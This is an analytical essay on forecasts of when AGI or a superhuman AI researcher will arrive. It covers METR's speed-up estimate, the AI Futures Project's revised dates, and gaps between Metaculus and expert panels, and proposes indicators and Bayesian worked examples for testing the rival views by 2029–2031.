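On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The five months mentioned in press accounts is how far METR's estimate is ahead of the *AI 2027* story, not the change in the forecasts. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his own median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

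Kokotajlo's forecast dates have moved later and then earlier again. According to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By early 2026 he expected an automated coder in late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that to mid-2028, and by August his date was 2027 again.

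Lifland and colleagues take METR's result to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those futures is February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May.

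This procedure makes sense if METR's number is right. But it would keep fewer than 400 of the 10,000 simulated futures, and these are the model's most extreme. If the true speed-up is 1.3, which METR said would not surprise it, the model was roughly right before and the new date is much too early. The authors say they don't yet know why their model was wrong.

They also used simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that Claude handles gives late 2027, and extending the trend in Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but they all rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect several of them at once.

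The table's condition that nobody slows down also matters. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. After OpenAI's pauses this autumn, a slowdown is no longer a remote possibility.

Mowshowitz, who is also very worried about AI, puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in that community still think the extreme risks are a few years away, not a few months. It also describes the community as a small world. Its members read the same report in the same week, so the many shorter forecasts that followed are closer to one piece of evidence than to many independent ones.

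### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Metaculus's forecast of 2028 is about 22 years earlier than the expert panel's 2050. Part of that gap comes from differing definitions. Metaculus's "weakly general" AI has to pass a few set tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its stronger version must also pass a long conversation test and direct a robot that assembles a model car. Metaculus's median forecast for the stronger version is four years later, so about 18 years of the gap remain.

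Question wording could account for much of the remaining 18-year gap between Metaculus and the panel. In the AI Impacts survey, people asked for the chance of human-level AI by a certain year were more cautious than people asked for the year in which it would reach a certain chance. Sarma and colleagues report a shift of 10 to 15 years. If an effect that large separated Metaculus from the panel, only 3 to 8 years of real disagreement would remain.

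The AI Impacts survey is a strange example of such effects. Its median dates for the automation of every task and of every occupation are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, which full automation of labour also requires. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation, so the two dates should be nearly the same. Many researchers evidently have no settled view on the question. Their answers also change quickly. A year earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164.

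The forecasters surveyed by AI Digest and the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered nearly the same question about when machines will outdo workers at every task. The forecasters' median was 2030, and the researchers' was 2047. Different definitions can't explain the 17-year gap. Some of it may come from the 15 months or so between the surveys, and some from who took part, because AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X.

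The AI Futures Project and the expert panel disagree even more clearly. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's median date for an easier target, AI that beats nine in ten professionals at desk work, is 2050. Adjusting for the definitions would widen this 22-year gap. The panel answered before METR's report, but if its members shifted their forecasts by three years, as Lifland did, 19 years would remain. The assumption of no slowdown might explain a few more. Most of the gap, perhaps 15 years or more, is therefore real disagreement about AI.

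The panel's later date may reflect a tendency to underestimate how fast AI improves. Superforecasters and specialists both badly underestimated progress in mathematics, and the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is still underestimating progress. But the AI Futures forecasters have had to revise their models toward both earlier and later dates within two years, and neither group's AGI forecast has yet been proved right or wrong.

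Better forecasts of test scores might not lead forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view can expect test scores to rise as fast as Lifland expects and still think AGI is decades away, because Erdil
considers the scores much weaker evidence of how close AGI is.

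## Evidence that would tell the two apart by 2029

Only an outcome that Lifland and Erdil predict differently can show which of them is right about when AGI will arrive, and test scores can't do this. An observation helps if its likelihood ratio is far from 1, meaning it is much more probable if one of them is right than if the other is. Most news about AI is about equally probable either way.

### Two hypotheses that can fail

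The two hypotheses are that AI will bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution by the end of 2031, or that it will keep improving as a useful technology without bringing such change by then. Stated this loosely, both are too easy to defend, because an optimist could call one cured disease a transformation and a sceptic could dismiss 12% economic growth as an ordinary boom.

A test fixed in advance would prevent this. The one below is a proposal and comes from no source. Transformative change has arrived if at least one of these things has happened by 31 December 2031:

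- World output has grown by at least 15% in a single year, about five times its usual rate, and not because it was recovering from a slump.
- AI systems do, without human help, at least half of the work (counted in hours) that Americans did for pay in 2026.
- A panel of leading researchers in a major science, such as biology, agrees that the last five years brought as much progress as the fifty before them.

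The second hypothesis is false if any of the three conditions is met. It is also false if AI stops improving, for example if the best models of 2031 are no better at real work than those of 2028. In that case both hypotheses would be wrong, though the calculations below count this outcome as no transformative change. AGI could arrive in 2030 even if none of the three conditions is met by the deadline.

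### News that would not help

In July 2025, members of the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on, and were surprised to find none. They later described what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk. Both teams thought AI might outscore the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on ARC-AGI-3 too, so another saturated benchmark would not surprise either team.

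A model can also score well for reasons other than ability. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of a Llama 4 model that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released.

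The probabilities in this table are illustrations. The crash figures are the ones used earlier for AGI.

| Event before 2029 | Chance if transformative change is coming by 2031 | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading benchmark saturates | 99% | 95% | 1.04 |
| An AI company raises a record sum | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
| An AI company's leader names a new date for AGI | 99% | 97% | 1.02 |
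| A company gives a striking demonstration | 99% | 98% | 1.01 |
| AI shares crash | 30% | 45% | 0.67 |

Even if the first four events were independent, seeing all of them would raise an estimate of 25% only to about 29%.

A demonstration is weak evidence because the company chooses what to show. Suppose it tries 200 tasks, and its system has a 2% chance of success at each. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and the company can publish just that success.

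A funding round shows what investors believe, and an executive's new predicted date for AGI shows at most what that executive believes. Revenue is somewhat better evidence because it comes from customers who have used the product, but its growth can mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding the companies together. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

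The embarrassing AI mistakes that critics like to cite are also uninformative. Both teams wrote in 2025 that they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, so a viral video of an agent booking a flight to the wrong city should change few minds.

Another proposal is to watch whether trends stay smooth. According to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), AI remains within "normal science" as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. This test would not separate the two hypotheses, because *AI 2027* also forecasts continuous progress. A time horizon that doubled every four months without interruption would be predictable and could still lead to transformation by 2031.

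### What people have bet on

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage set out a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that specifies what would prove each of them wrong. It lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

At those odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 10/11, or 91%, sure of winning to take Brundage's side. But both men have promised to give their money away whatever happens, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are also weak evidence of Marcus's confidence, since he only needed to think he had more than a 9% chance of winning.

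Ordinary adults might manage four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code would each need an expert. The other four tasks are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, making a Nobel-quality discovery, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The list has no physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

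An AI system that completed the first six tasks would still need two of the last four, including at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence of general ability, as both men agreed in advance. A win for Marcus would be much weaker evidence against it, because AI could take over most office work in 2027 and still be unable to write a good novel.

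The judges have to decide whether each task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. This stops Marcus from winning merely because nobody had a commercial reason to attempt a task, but it leaves a lot to the judges' opinion. The mathematics task needed clarifying after critics raised problems with it, and it now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, an early crowd of 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

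Elon Musk accepted neither of the two bets Marcus offered him on AI progress. In 2022 Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Marcus (2022) offered him a $100,000 bet under which AGI had to meet at least three of five benchmarks. Marcus made the second offer after Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the second bet to $10 million.

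### Where the two teams now differ

In their joint statement, both teams also predicted that early 2029 would probably look much like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI not making scientific discoveries independently. They thought strong AGI would probably not have arrived by then, defining it as AI that does virtually everything people do as well as the best humans, but faster and cheaper. The *AI 2027* team barely agreed with this. Their median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

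The events of 2029 can now help show which team was right, because the two no longer expect the same things of that year. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. Since those odds are close to even, the absence of such AI at the start of 2028 would be only weak evidence against their forecast. If it still doesn't exist at the start of 2029, and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, the forecast will look much worse.

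Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would refute their "normal technology" view: companies developing and deploying strong AGI within a decade. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Their opponents' general position is harder to refute by 2031, because in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement in 2 to 10 years, a period that runs until 2035 if counted from 2025.

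Some scholars doubt that evidence can settle the argument. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes it as a philosophical disagreement about the history and future of technological change more than a factual one about the technology. The paper finds that the camps differ over whether intelligence needs a biological body, what period a prediction should cover, and what path technologies normally follow. These differences explain why people draw opposite conclusions from the same chart. But two people who disagree on these questions can still agree on how to count American jobs in 2029, and the result may surprise one of them much more than the other.

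### Ten indicators

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They also list areas to watch, including economic value and reasoning on unfamiliar problems, but set no numerical thresholds for them.

In the table below, "own" marks a threshold or test not taken from any source. The expected readings are also rough judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

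| Indicator and threshold | Check at end of | Who would measure it | Expected if change is coming by 2031 | Expected if it is not | Who set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research | 2027 | Outside evaluators inside several companies | 60–90% | 30–60% | Sarma and colleagues |
| The best models improve at least 4 times as fast as in 2024–25, for a full year | 2028 | METR or a similar group | 4 times or more | 1.5 to 2.5 times | Own |
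| OpenAI's automated researcher answers unpublished research questions as well as a human team | 2028 | The scientists who supplied the questions | They accept its results about as often | It does the engineering, but they reject most results | OpenAI's date (March 2028), own test |
| Clients accept AI's work as often as experienced freelancers' on 500 randomly chosen messy jobs | 2028 | Epoch AI or a university | About as often | At most two-thirds as often | Own |
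| Over six months in one job, AI improves as much as a new employee | 2028 | Employers with outside researchers | It does in most jobs | It improves mainly when its maker releases a new model | Own |
| "Powerful AI" beats experienced professionals at 90% of desk tasks | 2028 | A panel that doesn't know who did the work | 70–95% | 40–70% | Anthropic's date (January 2029), own test |
| AI finishes 80% of real software projects of 80 or more working hours, unaided | 2029 | METR or a similar group | 80% or more | Under 50% | Sarma and colleagues' event, own figures |
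| Americans use AI in 25% of their working hours | 2029 | Household surveys | 25–50% | 5–15% | Own |
| Employment in the most exposed occupations falls 15% relative to other jobs, at all ages, while the industries concerned produce more | 2029 | US labour statistics and payroll records | Down 10–30% | Down 0–5%, mostly among the young | Own |
| US output per hour grows at least 5% a year for two years | 2029 | US labour statistics | 3–8% | 1–3% | Own |

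The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because its threshold could be met under either hypothesis. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that the company says Claude leads rose from almost nothing to 26% in about six months, so it could pass half in 2027 either way. Sarma and colleagues themselves caution that companies may need more and more automation just to keep progress at its present speed.

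The second row therefore measures how fast the models improve. Whoever measures this must publish the method first, because the choice of analysis can change the result. Lorica reports that in METR's study of Anthropic, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending only on how the data were analyzed, so the same data could fall above or below a threshold of 2.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* gives a related test of whether AI systems "materially improve" their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. A model that cleaned its own training data overnight might already pass this test, while a fourfold speed-up would be much harder to achieve by accident.

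For software projects, performance on real work is better evidence than performance on test tasks. On METR's tests, the 80% time horizon was about 4 hours in March 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 80 hours in August 2027. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the comparable figure was only about 16 minutes in October 2026. At the same rate, it would reach 80 hours in July 2029, but if it doubled every 19 months, as OpenAI's figures suggest, it would take until about 2039. The end of 2029 is a good time to check because it falls between the July 2029 and 2039 projections.

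The employment row includes output because a recession would also reduce employment. If insurers employ fewer clerks while handling more claims, something else is doing work that clerks used to do. If the number of claims handled also falls, the cause may have nothing to do with AI.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single result dramatically changed policy. People also dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it. Their warning is good advice for governments, since the right response to a new capability depends on circumstances. But anyone who wants to find out whether they are wrong has to write down beforehand what would change their mind, or they can explain away whatever happens.

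### An update worked through

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative change by the end of 2031 a 25% chance. She thinks AI has a 60% chance of passing the test of learning on the job by the end of 2028 if the change is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.6/0.2, or 3.

| | Change by 2031 | No change by 2031 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 | 0.30 |
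| AI fails | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 | 0.70 |

If AI passes, the chance of change rises to 0.15/0.30, or 50%. If it fails, the chance falls to 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. A pass would change her estimate more than a failure would because she thought a pass was less likely. She can check her arithmetic in advance, because her two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to her current one: 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 14.3% = 25%.

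The starting estimate matters as much as the test. Someone who starts at 7% would move to about 18% after a pass and 3.6% after a failure. Even 25% is arguably too high, because it came from counting the years since 2012 without human-level AI, and transformative change probably also needs time for AI to spread.

Multiplying the ratios for all ten indicators would overstate the evidence, because the indicators overlap. If two independent indicators each had a ratio of 3, seeing both would raise a 25% estimate to 75%. But AI that can learn a job will probably also do well at messy paid work. Suppose AI that passes the first test has a 90% chance of passing the second if transformative change is coming and a 75% chance if not. The second pass then has a ratio of only 1.2, and the estimate rises to about 55%.

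### Forecasts that alter what they predict

A forecast of AGI, unlike a forecast of rain, can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which speeds up AI, while pessimistic ones may slow it. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The chip industry then built its plans around it, because companies expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

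Forecasters can also try to prevent what they predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Vice President JD Vance had read the group's *AI 2027*, so its writing reaches people who could act on it. In November, Lifland and colleagues called a pause or substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent" in the same post in which they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

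If no such system exists in 2028 because governments heeded the warning and slowed AI development, the forecast will seem to have failed. Critics could fairly reply that anyone whose prediction failed could use this excuse. Deciding in advance what would count as a slowdown would address that objection.

### Forecasts with conditions

A conditional forecast is usually void if its condition fails, so a substantial slowdown before 2028 would make the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 neither right nor wrong. One possible rule (again not taken from any source) is to call a slowdown substantial only if the three leading companies each delay their largest training run by at least six months because of a law, an agreement or a safety decision. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 would not meet this rule. Delays caused by a chip shortage wouldn't either, because they wouldn't be deliberate.

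Conditional questions are also more useful to decision-makers. As Sarma and colleagues observe, an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether her actions would change that probability. She needs one forecast for a world with an international agreement to slow down and another for a world without one.

The agreement may not explain the difference between two such forecasts, because governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is moving fast.

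| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of transformative change with a slowdown | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of transformative change without one | 80% | 10% |

A slowdown makes change less likely on both paths. Yet change occurs in about 44% of cases with a slowdown and only 32% of those without, because most slowdowns happen on the fast path, where change is more likely. Someone who looked only at those totals would wrongly conclude that a slowdown makes change more likely. The official should therefore ask what would happen if governments imposed the same agreement whichever path AI was on.

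### Evidence that comes late

Outsiders often learn about progress months after it happens. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date. If research were moving four times as fast as before, a four-month delay would hide sixteen months of progress at the old rate.

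According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders and policymakers find it hard to judge how fast AI is progressing, because most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories. Sarma and colleagues suggest that laboratories could share their data with regulators or a trusted independent body. They expect individual companies to be reluctant, because a company that reported alone might help its competitors or attract regulation. Until such an arrangement exists, anyone judging the forecasts should wait at least six months after a check date before concluding that AI has missed a threshold.

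Economic evidence may come later still, and whether it gives any warning depends on how the change happens. On the gradual view, weaker AI transforms much of the economy before the strongest systems exist. Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that slow takeoff means growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious. On the rapid view, AI first speeds up research inside a few laboratories, and its abilities improve sharply before most firms have changed anything.

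If jobs and output show no clear signs of transformative change by the end of 2029, that would be strong evidence against gradual change but hardly any against sudden change. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative change a 25% chance, split evenly between gradual and sudden. She thinks the chance of seeing clear signs by then is 80% if the change is gradual, 20% if it is sudden and 10% if none is coming. If no signs appear, her probability of gradual change falls from 12.5% to about 3%, while her probability of sudden change stays at 12.5%.

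Most of her remaining probability would then be on the kind of change that gives the least warning. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that governments base security measures on what AI systems can do, including unreleased systems. They argue that help for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labour market, but that governments would have to set up the programmes beforehand, because the legislation alone can take years.
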